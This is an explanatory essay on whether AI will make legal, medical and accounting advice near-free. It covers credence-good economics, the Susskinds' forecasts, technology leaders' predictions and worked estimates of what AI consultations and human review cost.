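# Whether AI will make legal, medical and accounting advice near-free, and how fast

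## What professionals sell and what "near-free" could mean

Lawyers, doctors and accountants sell knowledge that most of their clients lack, and the law reserves some of their work for licence holders. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have been able to ask a chatbot legal, medical and accounting questions, often for free. Economists, forecasters and the professions disagree about whether this will make professional advice nearly free, and how soon. Some of the disagreement arises because "advice" covers several products with very different costs.

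Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, fell behind on payments for a mobile home and faced eviction. She lost her first case and couldn't afford a lawyer. According to Marcus in *The new public defender* (The Independent), she then ran her own appeal, using ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity to look for errors in the judge's decisions, research case law and draft her responses. She overturned the eviction and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. According to a 2019 report for a campaign group, cited in eDiscovery Today's *Leading Eviction Law Firm Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2023), 97% of Los Angeles County renters in eviction proceedings had no lawyer, while 88% of landlords had one.

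### The four parts of professional work

A lawyer who takes on a case like White's finds out the facts, gives advice, acts for the client and answers for mistakes. Doctors and accountants do the same four things.

| Part of the work | Lawyer | Doctor | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out the facts | Reads the lease and the notice, questions the tenant | Takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests | Goes through receipts, bank records and ledgers |
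| Giving advice | Explains which defence could work | Explains the likely illness and the treatments | Explains which deductions the rules allow |
| Acting for the client | Files papers, speaks in court | Prescribes, operates | Submits the tax return, signs the audit |
| Answering for mistakes | Lawsuits, court fines, loss of licence | Lawsuits, loss of licence | Lawsuits, fines, loss of licence |

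An AI answer, meaning information or a draft for which no professional takes responsibility, supplies the advice and some of the fact-finding. A chatbot can read a photograph of an eviction notice and look for flaws such as wrong or missing entries, which can give the tenant a defence, according to a class blog at Stanford Law School. But the chatbot depends on what the user thinks to mention or upload, and it cannot press on a patient's abdomen to find where it hurts.

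Software can already fill in a form and send it, so the main thing it lacks to act for a client is permission. State and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed professionals, according to Perrone's Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its rules for a trial in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions. As of July 2026 human doctors still reviewed every order, but the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. AI companies also set restrictions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to automate high-stakes legal or medical steps without human review, or to offer other people tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Neither rule applies to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own notice.

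The person who uses an AI answer is responsible for its mistakes. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for American users, people rely on the output at their sole risk and agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. The company caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous twelve months. Google and Anthropic also use disclaimers to shift liability to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

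A checked service is advice or work that a licensed person has reviewed and is responsible for, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. OpenAI's *Service terms* for ChatGPT for Healthcare, for example, require the clinician to verify the information and use independent judgment about the patient. A licence does not guarantee that the professional checks the work, but it gives the court and the client somebody to hold to account. Marcus reports that a California court fined an attorney $10,000 over an appeal in which, by the judge's count, 21 of 23 citations were invented.

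Some clients already buy the parts separately. In a 2025 survey of legal consumers, 21% had split the tasks with their lawyer or other provider, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Solicitors Journal's *Unbundled legal services reach new heights*. The share was 39% among people who needed help with probate (settling a dead person's estate).

### Why buyers find the work hard to judge

Professional advice is a standard example of what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A patient who feels well after an operation cannot tell whether tablets would have worked as well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors and their families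 may be healthier, but the gap is what one would expect if surgeons sell some unnecessary operations to patients who cannot tell.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a market game to quantify the problem. A consumer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal chances, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem. The expensive treatment costs 6 and solves either. If no rule binds the experts, selfish ones always give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Consumers foresee this and expect to gain 5 on average before paying. Since they can keep 1.6 by staying away, and prices are whole numbers, they will pay no more than 3. Competition brings the price down to 3, which leaves the consumer with 2 on average and the expert with 1. No one with a big problem is cured. Honest treatment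 would have cost 4 on average and left the two sides 6 to share instead of 3, so distrust and cheating together eliminate half the possible gain.

In the game, a liability rule obliges the expert to solve whatever problem the consumer has. When Erlei had people play both roles, liability made the market more efficient, but letting consumers verify which treatment they had received did not. Each game lasted one round, so the experts had no reputation to protect, whereas real professionals usually do. Still, the result offers a reason why a client might pay for the fourth part of the work separately from the advice.

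### How each profession charges

Lawyers mainly charge by the hour or by the task. Large firms usually bill companies by the hour, while private clients in Britain mostly pay a fixed fee for a whole job, such as a will or a house purchase. The Law Gazette reports that in the Legal Services Consumer Panel's 2025 findings, 57% of bills were fixed and 10% were hourly. American lawyers who represent injured people often take a share of the damages instead.

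How a professional bills determines who gains first when AI saves time. If software halves the hours a contract takes, an hourly bill also halves unless the firm raises its rate. Under a fixed fee, the lawyer keeps the saving until a competitor offers a lower price.

Accountants usually quote a fixed fee for a tax return or a small company's yearly accounts, and often bill other advice by the hour. For an audit, an outside accountant negotiates a fee with a company, examines its books and signs an opinion on them. The company pays, but investors and lenders rely on the signed opinion, and the law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to obtain one. A program that examined the books for free would not by itself meet that requirement.

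Patients and doctors seldom negotiate the price of medical care. Medicare, the American government's insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, sets a fee for each service. It assigns points for the doctor's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance, adjusts them for local prices, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount. The fee therefore includes a charge for the doctor's liability for mistakes. Private insurers negotiate their own fees. In Britain the National Health Service (NHS) pays hospital doctors a salary and pays family practices largely by the number of patients on their lists.

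A patient's payment differs from the price of care because insurers and taxpayers cover the rest. After meeting a yearly deductible, a Medicare patient generally pays a fifth of the approved fee, or $30 for a $150 visit. An NHS patient pays nothing to see a family doctor. Patients also contribute through premiums and taxes, whether or not they visit. A free chatbot saves the NHS patient a wait and a journey but no fee, and each visit it makes unnecessary frees a doctor's time for someone else. Fees also influence what doctors do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite research showing that the frequency of caesarean births relative to normal births changes with the gap between insurers' fees for the two.

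### Three prices

A product is near-free when its price is close to its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and that cost is so low that the user pays little or nothing. Once a publisher has written a tax guide, for example, supplying one more download costs almost nothing. Arguments about AI and professional fees often go wrong because they switch between the price of an answer, the price of a checked service and the full cost to the user.

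Answers to ordinary questions are already near-free. When the Tenants' Union of NSW, an Australian renters' organisation, tested chatbots on a question about a landlord's notice to leave, it used the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot without signing in.

The cost of checking sets a floor on the price of a checked service. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe how computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. According to the Stanford class blog, lawyers at a partner organisation spend 30 to 60 minutes drafting a letter that asks a landlord to adapt a home for a disabled tenant. If a lawyer's time costs $200 an hour and checking an AI draft takes ten minutes, the cost of the letter falls from between $100 and $200 to about $33, which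 is a large cut but still not near-free. Going lower would require quicker checking, or clients and courts that accept letters no lawyer has read.

The full cost of advice to the user is its price plus the user's own time and the expected loss from errors. MassLandlords, in *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions*, warns landlords that mistakes in AI-written forms and notices can delay or cancel an eviction case, losing them time and money. Marcus describes a defendant without a lawyer, in a dispute with a school board, whose pleadings contained 42 legal authorities that do not exist. She may have paid nothing for the AI's answers, but she bore the harm to her case.

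Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, give the full cost a precise form. (The three work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI.) In their model a person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or give up. Write v for the value of winning, p for the lawyer's fee, d for the cost in effort of drafting the papers oneself, and a for the share of that effort which AI removes. A lawyer wins with probability π_L, and a person alone wins with the lower probability π_S. Going alone beats hiring a lawyer when

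p ≥ (1 − a)d + (π_L − π_S)v.

The right-hand side is the full cost of doing without the lawyer, which is the remaining drafting effort plus the extra chance of losing multiplied by what is at stake. AI shrinks the first term towards zero. The model holds the chances of winning fixed, so AI doesn't change the second term, which grows with the stakes. If AI also improved the odds of people without lawyers, the second term would shrink too.

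### New use and substitution

To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose a lawyer costs $3,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person alone wins 50% of the time and spends effort worth $1,000 on drafting. Without AI, people give up on claims worth less than $2,000, go to court alone for claims up to about $6,700, and hire a lawyer for anything larger. If AI removes 80% of the drafting effort, people go to court alone for claims between $400 and about $9,300.

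People with claims between $400 and $2,000 would otherwise have given up, so theirs is new use, meaning the use of AI by someone who would have gone without advice. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a real example, a London renter who used AI to draft his case against a rent increase of £17.92 a month, a sum too small to justify a lawyer. People with claims between $6,700 and $9,300 would otherwise have paid $3,000, so theirs is substitution, meaning the use of AI in place of a professional they would have paid. A shopkeeper who drops her accountant and has a chatbot prepare her tax return is another example of substitution. Both groups add to the number of people in court without a lawyer, but only substitution takes income from the profession.

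White's case fits neither label neatly. She had more than $70,000 at stake, so the invented figures put the full cost of going alone above $21,000, and under the model she would have hired a lawyer. She could not afford one, and the model leaves out people who lack the money. She also had help. Marcus mentions a court-appointed attorney in the first case, and Tangermann writes in *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* that she had been working with a local tenant advocacy network.

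Price sensitivity, which economists call elasticity, is how much the quantity bought falls when the price rises. It can differ between services, so a company may respond to a fee increase by moving its routine contracts to a cheaper law firm while keeping the expensive one for a takeover.

### The positions and the disputed questions

Richard and Daniel Susskind, who write about the future of the professions, argue that machines will gradually take over most professional work. Some forecasters expect expert advice to be free within about a decade. Others, many of them economists, expect answers to be cheap while professional fees stay high, because clients are paying for checked work, responsibility and trust.

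These positions part on five questions:

- Can AI do a whole professional job unaided, including the fact-finding and the action?
- Does the law allow it to? David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor quoted in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), says that licensing exists to keep legal services at a high quality, and that it can also prop up the profession's earnings.
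- Have fees for checked services fallen?
- Do people use AI instead of a professional they would have paid, or where they would have had no advice?
- How fast does professional practice change once a tool works?

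## The Susskinds' argument that machines will take over professional work

Richard Susskind, a legal scholar who began working on AI and law in the 1980s, and his son Daniel, an economist, published *The Future of the Professions* in 2015 and an updated edition in 2022. They interviewed about 100 people, including both professionals and people trying to solve the same problems in other ways. They concluded that machines will gradually take over much of the work that lawyers, doctors and accountants do now. According to the publisher's summary on Prince Books' page, the expertise of the finest specialists will reach everyone, "often at no or low cost".

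### The grand bargain

In *The Future of the Professions*, a summary of their book of the same title, Susskind and Susskind (2018) begin by explaining why professions exist. Nobody can know everything, they argue, so people with a legal or medical problem turn to someone with the "practical expertise" to solve it. When print was the main store of knowledge, citizens and the state struck what the Susskinds call a grand bargain with each profession. The profession gets the right to provide certain services, often exclusively, and in return the public trusts it to look after its field of knowledge and serve clients properly. The bargain is the Susskinds' interpretation of licensing and custom, not an agreement anyone signed.

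The Susskinds think the public gets a poor deal from the professions. Most people and organisations cannot afford first-rate professionals, and many cannot afford any. Professionals still share knowledge in old ways although better ones exist. Their work is hard for outsiders to follow, sometimes because it is complicated and sometimes, the Susskinds suspect, on purpose, as with the wigs and arcane language of a British court. Only a few people have the best expertise, so few clients benefit from it.

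Of the Susskinds' complaints about the professions, cost matters most for the price of advice. This complaint fits Los Angeles eviction cases, where hardly any renters had a lawyer, but fits less well where an insurer or the state pays. The Susskinds' critics sometimes miss that if most people cannot afford a professional today, cheap expertise will at first mostly serve people who would otherwise go without advice, rather than replace professionals.

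### From jobs to tasks

The Susskinds argue that a job is a bundle of tasks, which technology takes over unevenly. J.P. Morgan's program COIN, for example, scans commercial loan agreements in seconds, work that had reportedly taken lawyers and loan officers about 360,000 hours a year. The Susskinds think it is a mistake to expect a lawyer to arrive at work one day and find a robot at the desk. They illustrate the mistake with a picture that *The Economist* printed with its review of the book, "Professor Dr Robot QC", which shows a robot with a lawyer's wig, a doctor's stethoscope and an accountant's ledger.

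In the public lecture *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, Susskind and Susskind (2017) describe how a task changes once someone has separated it from the rest of the job. For example, an accountant might work out each client's deductions from scratch. The firm first writes a standard checklist, then builds software that applies it, and finally puts the software online for clients to use themselves. The last step, which the Susskinds call externalisation, is the one that can make a service near-free.

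In the medium run, the Susskinds expect professionals to move to new tasks and do not expect mass unemployment. They list 13 new roles, including data scientist and process analyst, but doubt that people with traditional training will be the best candidates.

Economists were once confident that machines could do routine tasks but not non-routine ones. Daniel Susskind (2023) reports in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* that economists have become far more agnostic about the limits of what machines can do. This supports the Susskinds' refusal to name any task as permanently safe from automation, though uncertainty about a limit is weaker support than evidence that no limit exists.

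### Two futures and seven models

The Susskinds see two futures. In one, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently, as when doctors see patients by video call or tax accountants use software for harder calculations. In the other, machines take over the professionals' tasks, either working alone or operated by people with quite different training.

In the first future, clients still buy a checked service, whereas in the second they can accept an unchecked answer, which can be near-free.

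One of the Susskinds' favourite examples of displacement is eBay, where buyers and sellers resolved 60 million disputes a year online without lawyers, 52 million of them without any human mediator. The total is 40 times the number of civil claims filed in England and Wales. But few people would hire a lawyer over an undelivered parcel, so most of those disputes would never have gone to one. Tax software is a better example of substitution. About 48 million Americans used it in 2014, though an unknown share would otherwise have filled in the forms by hand.

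The Susskinds identify seven models for producing and sharing expertise, including the traditional one and several that fall between it and full automation. The traditional model, according to practicePRO (2016), a service for Canadian lawyers, is face-to-face work that clients usually pay for by the hour.

| Model | Who or what supplies the expertise | Example | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|---|
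| Traditional | A professional who deals with the client directly | A solicitor advising in an office | A fee |
| Networked experts | Professionals who work through an online platform | Doctor on Demand, for medical consultations | A fee |
| Para-professional | A less expert person with a capable system | A nurse practitioner using software that diagnoses skin lesions | A fee, unless an insurer or the state pays |
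| Knowledge engineering | A system that specialists build from what experts know | Online tax preparation software | A charge, or nothing |
| Communities of experience | People who have had the same problem | PatientsLikeMe, where patients compare treatments | Nothing |
| Embedded knowledge | Rules inside a device or program | A golf cart that slows down near children | Part of the product's price |
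| Machine-generated | A system that produces the expertise itself | Lex Machina, which predicts the outcome of patent cases | A charge, or nothing |

In their lecture the Susskinds name three ways to put expertise online. A firm can charge for it, a government or charity can give it away, or users can own it in common, as with Wikipedia. The last four models in the table are suited to being free because they don't take a professional's time for each new user. The first three always take a professional's or a nurse's time, so they can be cheaper than today's service but not near-free. A tenant who asks a free chatbot about an eviction notice is using the machine-generated model. The Susskinds call it the most radical of the models and warn readers against treating it as the only one.

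### Why machines need not reason like people

Many professionals reply that their work calls for judgement, which they say no machine has. The Susskinds' answer grew out of a mistake made in their own field. In the 1980s Richard Susskind worked with Phillip Capper, the leading expert on a British statute on time limits for legal claims. They turned Capper's knowledge into the Latent Damage System, a decision tree with more than two million paths. This method required an expert who could explain each step. Chess champions and experienced doctors often cannot, so researchers wrongly assumed that their skill could not be automated.

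The Susskinds use the term "AI Fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. In 1997, for example, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without anyone having to extract his intuition. It examined up to 330 million moves a second, while a strong player examines perhaps 100 in a whole turn.

The Susskinds apply the same reasoning to judgement. They argue that clients want a professional's judgement because they face uncertainty, so the useful test is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person. For example, a company facing a patent suit wants to know its chances. Lex Machina estimates them from records of over 100,000 past cases and, according to the Susskinds, does so more accurately than many lawyers, without using any knowledge of patent law. Stanford researchers built a system that compared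 photographs of skin lesions with 129,450 past cases and matched leading dermatologists. In his 2025 book *How to Think About AI*, Richard Susskind contrasts "process-thinkers", who care how a system works, with "outcome-thinkers", who care about its results, according to Attorney at Work's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*.

This answers the objection that machines cannot think, but it leaves another problem open. Someone can check the outcome in all of these examples, since a chess game has a winner, a lawsuit ends in a ruling and a laboratory can test a lesion. Much professional advice is a credence good, meaning that the client may never learn how good it was, for example whether a will was well drafted or a settlement was too low. In those cases, neither the client nor the developer has a score to show that the machine is better.

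### The timetable, then and now

The Susskinds gave no date in their original forecast. They expected both futures to develop in parallel "for now, and in the medium term", and displacement to dominate "in the long run". Lester (2020), in *New Technology and Professional Work*, puts their horizon at up to five decades, or about 2065 if counted from 2015.

Richard Susskind now gives earlier dates. He spoke in June 2026 at a London event hosted by Axiom, which supplies companies with lawyers and reported his remarks in *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026). He said that AI would mainly make legal teams more productive for the next two to three years, and that by the 2030s it would let non-lawyers handle work that used to need a lawyer. He also said that in 2022 leading developers thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive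 tasks, was 20 to 40 years away, and that many now say five to ten.

Richard Susskind's most definite forecast comes in the thirtieth-anniversary edition of his 1996 book, *The Future of Law*. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes him as expecting generative AI to be "reliable for most practical purposes" by the early 2030s. Most systems will then need no human supervision, he writes, and keeping a person in the loop "will more likely diminish than improve performance". Clients might still seek out the finest lawyers in critical situations. His forecast is about what the systems will be able to do, and he gives no year by which fees will fall. If he is right, the conditions for displacement will be in place within about a decade, close to the dates some technology leaders give.

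Daniel Susskind has paid more attention to what people will go on doing. In a lecture at Gresham College, Daniel Susskind (2025) described a contest between machines that replace workers and machines that raise the demand for them, and said that the second effect has tended to win so far. In *What will remain for people to do* he supposes that AI becomes better than people at every useful task and finds three reasons why some work would remain:

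- People would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks. Suppose AI drafts contracts a hundred times as fast as a person but settles frightened patients only twice as fast. While computing power is scarce, it pays to spend it on contracts and leave the patients to people.
- Some customers prefer a human process for its own sake.
- Some decisions are moral ones, and people believe that a human being should make them.

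The first reason explains why people would still have work, but not what they would earn. The other two could support a fee, since a customer who insists on a human being has to pay for that person's time. His 2026 book for parents, *What Should My Children Do?*, makes a similar argument. According to a review on Penguin Random House's page for the book, he expects people to trust human judges with moral decisions and to value human empathy in healthcare.

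The views of father and son are therefore harder to treat as one position than they were in 2015. Richard Susskind thinks a human supervisor will usually make the result worse, while Daniel Susskind thinks people will want one anyway in some matters. Both could be right, in which case some clients will pay extra for human supervision that doesn't make the advice more accurate.

### Objections and replies

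Lester's main criticism is that occupations change more often than they disappear. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American occupations were at risk of automation. Other researchers, who looked at the tasks inside each job, estimated that about 9% of jobs across richer countries were likely to vanish. McKinsey estimated that 60% of occupations could have at least a third of their tasks automated, but only 5% could be fully automated.

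The Susskinds can accept most of this, since they too expect tasks to go before jobs do, but they add that the set of tasks in which people beat machines keeps shrinking. Lester concedes that the lower estimates count the tasks a machine can do directly and give less weight to new arrangements that make a task unnecessary. For example, a program doesn't need to speak in court if the parties settle online. All of these estimates also predate ChatGPT. The dispute is about employment, and advice could become much cheaper even if Lester is right about jobs, because he himself expects complicated but repetitive work to become standardised and sensitive to price.

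He also thinks the Susskinds treat professional work as the application of technical knowledge and neglect work that involves interpretation, conflicting values and ethics. He writes that they suggest contracts, organisations and markets could replace professional ethics. A reviewer for the London School of Economics was surprised that a book co-written by a lawyer set liability and accountability aside.

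The Susskinds reply that professions exist because clients need their knowledge. According to 2Civility's *Future Law*, they consider trust, reassurance and regulation secondary, because nobody would need these if clients did not first need the knowledge. On personal contact, they point to systems that detect human emotions, and to nurses who could use a diagnostic program and show more sympathy than many specialists do.

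The Susskinds' reply on trust works better as an explanation of how professions arose than as a prediction of what clients will pay for. A company might have first hired an auditor for expertise but now keep one mainly because lenders want a signature from somebody they can sue. Erlei's market game, in which making experts liable helped, supports the same conclusion.

Hilborne (2026) reports in *Sales* that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, expects a smaller but better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to supervise AI. Richard Susskind forecasts nearly the opposite. Evidence could settle part of the disagreement, because supervisors improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If AI becomes reliable enough, they could introduce more than they correct, as Susskind expects. Evidence about accuracy would not settle who is responsible for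 the remaining errors.

A further objection is that even if the argument shows that machines will take over professional work, it doesn't show when. The Susskinds' record on dates is mixed. In the 1980s they thought no computer would beat the world chess champion. In 1996 Richard Susskind correctly predicted that lawyers and clients would communicate mainly by email, though by his account the Law Society of England and Wales accused him of bringing the profession into disrepute. But in 2017 he told his audience that most advanced economies expected driverless vehicles to dominate the roads by the mid-2020s, and in late 2026 people still drive nearly all cars and trucks.

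Richard Susskind's usual answer is that people overestimate the short term and underestimate the long term, a rule known as Amara's law, which Lester also cites. The rule makes a forecast hard to refute, because it leads us to expect slow progress now. The early-2030s forecast is more useful, because in a few years anyone will be able to check whether most legal AI runs safely without supervision.

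### Machine ability and social choice

Some steps in the argument depend on whether machines can perform the separate tasks that make up professional work, and whether they can do so without imitating human reasoning. Developments since 2015 have supported the Susskinds on these steps. The other steps depend on decisions by clients, firms and governments.

The Latent Damage System worked well, but law firms had little reason to buy it. By Richard Susskind's account, Capper always said that the system was better than he was, and it cut research from hours to minutes. But it was costly to build, clients were not pressing hard for lower fees, and firms that charged by the hour had little reason to save hours. Free guidance on the web then removed most of the interest in it. According to Rose, Susskind says that many elite firms still privately see AI as a way to raise profits within their existing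 structure. Clients can now bypass those firms much more easily than they could in 1988.

Legislators also have a choice, because they decide what work to reserve for licence holders. The Susskinds deny that technology determines the outcome, and they ask whether a society would want a machine to pass a life sentence or turn off life support, even if it could do so well. Richard Susskind makes a similar exception for criminal law, where society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". These exceptions cover grave decisions and do little to protect the fee for a routine contract or tax return.

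The price of advice also depends on who owns the systems that provide it. The Susskinds hope that online expertise will reach people who have never been able to afford it, but they warn that large technology companies could become the new gatekeepers. A company that controlled the best medical or legal system could charge well above marginal cost, much as the professions did under the grand bargain, so its advice might not be near-free even if machines did all the work.

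## Forecasts that expert advice will soon be free

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on *The Tonight Show* in February 2025 that a great doctor or a great teacher is rare today. He said AI will make their expertise "free, commonplace" over the next decade and gave "great medical advice" as an example, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*. He did not say whether a doctor would still check the advice. Other people who work in or comment on technology have made similar forecasts, and most of them earn money from AI.

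| Who, and their interest | When | Forecast | Due | Has the date passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | March 2021 | Programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Yes, and they do |
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks that lawyers and accountants do at a computer | February to August 2027 | No |
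| Vinod Khosla, investor in OpenAI | March 2026 | AI will be able to do most jobs, including those of physicians and accountants | About 2030 | No |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster with technology sponsors | November 2026 | AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field | 2030 | No |
| Vinod Khosla | December 2023 | Free doctors and lawyers | 2033 | No |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | February 2025 | Free "great medical advice" | 2035 | No |
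| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) | No |

Only Gates and Khosla forecast what people will pay. The other forecasts in the table are about what AI will be able to do, and they could come true without any professional lowering their fees.

### The forecasters' records and reasons

Altman's forecast is the only one in the table whose deadline has passed. Indie Hackers' *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) quotes an essay in which he predicted that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. The media scholar Dave Karpf objected that Altman was relying on a cultural faith in Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, when the big advances in AI had come from changes in chip design. Altman's prediction still came true, unless the programs don't count as thinking.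 But it was easy to meet, because he didn't specify how good the advice would be or what it would cost.

Khosla, a venture capitalist, put $50 million into OpenAI when it was valued at $1 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*. His forecast dates vary. In Business Insider's *AI could mean free doctors and lawyers for everybody in 10 years* (2023), he expected free doctors and lawyers within a decade. At a Forbes summit he gave 10 to 15 years for free or near-free doctors, but 20 to 25 years for full adoption, according to Quartz. In his September 2024 essay *AI*, he accepts that some societies will not let AI do jobs it could do. He imagines that a village in India might get better care than a patient at Stanford, because American doctors and hospitals would resist AI for longer. He also excludes heart surgery and similar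 procedures from the health care he expects to be near-free. With these conditions, he forecasts that the technology will be ready around 2030 and that many people will still be paying for a human doctor in the 2040s.

Suleyman's forecast has the next deadline. He told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* notes that Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Microsoft therefore has a commercial reason to give an early date, though that doesn't make the date wrong. By September 2027 it will be clear whether lawyers and accountants still do most of these tasks.

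In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he moved his forecast date forward within three months. AI has become extremely good at mathematics, where it can check its own results, and it recently solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Results in AI research can also be checked, because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method works. He therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to progress enough in a single year to match the best experts in every other field.

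Legal and medical advice comes last in Patel's argument, because nobody can check a will or a diagnosis as quickly as a proof. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. He has long argued that the models' weak ability to learn on the job holds them back.

Erdil doubts the step in the argument where AI speeds up its own improvement. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he says there is too little evidence that AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed amount of computing power and data. He puts the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%. He thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. Full automation would presumably include physical work, so AI that can do everything a tax adviser does could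 arrive well before 2040. Even the most cautious forecaster in the table gives no reason to think that AI will be unable to advise people in the 2030s.

### Why answers cost so little

The economic case for free advice begins with the fact that AI models can be copied. A new doctor takes a decade or more to train and can then see one patient at a time, whereas a company trains an AI model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. Khosla says in Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla’s AI Vision*: "If you can generate a billion doctors overnight, each becomes nearly free."

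Competition then pushes the price towards the marginal cost. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a price of $8 per million units of input and $40 per million units of output, which Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports as a 20% cut. Eight days later OpenAI released a rival model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the same prices. Altman wrote in February 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He expects it to settle near the cost of electricity. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* puts the energy used by an average ChatGPT question at about 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about a two-hundredth of a cent at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

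Anyone who charges for an ordinary answer also has to compete with free products that many people already use. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by spring 2026, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*, and more than a billion people now use AI of some kind.

Altman's tenfold rule applies to a fixed level of ability, but the price of the best available model can rise. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged twice as much as for its previous flagship, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out computing power. Even after November's price cut, OpenAI's flagship costs more than it did in the summer. The price of advice will fall more slowly for people who always want the best available than for people who are happy with last year's best.

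### The price of a long consultation

AI companies bill software developers by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a tenant uploads a thirty-page lease of 20,000 tokens and asks 20 questions of 200 tokens each. For each question, the model writes a 1,000-token answer and uses another 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, which the company bills as output. The software resends the lease and the whole conversation with every question, so the model receives 632,000 tokens of input in total. Companies charge much less for input that the model has already processed.

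The table uses the list prices for GPT-6.2 Astra in ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| Text | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the model has not seen before | 43,000 | $8.00 | $0.34 |
| Repeated input | 589,000 | $0.40 | $0.24 |
| Output, including hidden reasoning | 40,000 | $40.00 | $1.60 |
| Total | | | $2.18 |

A long consultation with the best model costs a couple of dollars, somewhat more than the "cents" people often mention. Cheaper models would cost less than a dollar. GPT-6 Sol would cost about 60 cents at the prices on OpenAI's rate card, and GPT-6 Luna, at the prices Yotta Labs lists, would cost about 8 cents even without a discount for repeated input. These are the prices developers pay, so the AI companies' own costs are probably lower.

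AI costs more to use on harder work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's best public model, set to its maximum effort, takes an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in a demanding set of tests. A difficult tax question might cost about that much, which is still less than a tenth of the price of an hour with a professional who charges $300.

### What ten minutes of review adds

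If this professional spends ten minutes reviewing the tenant's consultation, the review costs $50 and the total comes to about $52, a little over a sixth of the price of a full hour.

Review makes up 96% of the new price. If AI became ten times cheaper next year, as Altman's rule implies, the checked service would cost $50.22 instead of $52.18. Since cheaper AI can barely lower the price of a checked service any further, the forecasts of free professional advice depend on whether the review remains.

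Altman often says that AI will make intelligence "too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the phrase famous in 1954 by using it to describe future electricity. Nuclear fuel did turn out to be cheap, but customers still pay for power stations and power lines. Similarly, even if AI makes professional advice cheap to produce, clients will still have to pay for the time of the person who reviews it.

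Ten minutes may also be too short. The lease and the 20 answers together run to about 30,000 words, and reading them at 250 words a minute would take two hours and cost $600. A professional could finish in ten minutes only by reading a short draft and checking it against a few clauses, trusting the AI to have picked the right ones. Such a review would be unlikely to catch some mistakes, such as a clause the AI overlooked.

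Whether a review is worth $50 depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much is at stake. Write q for the share of consultations in which the AI makes a serious mistake, L for the loss such a mistake causes, and c for the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches. A review pays for itself when

q × c × L > $50.

If reviewers catch half of the AI's mistakes, a tenant who stands to lose $300 should pay for a review only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold falls to one time in 100 when $10,000 is at stake, and to one in 700 at $70,000, roughly the amount in Lynn White's eviction case.

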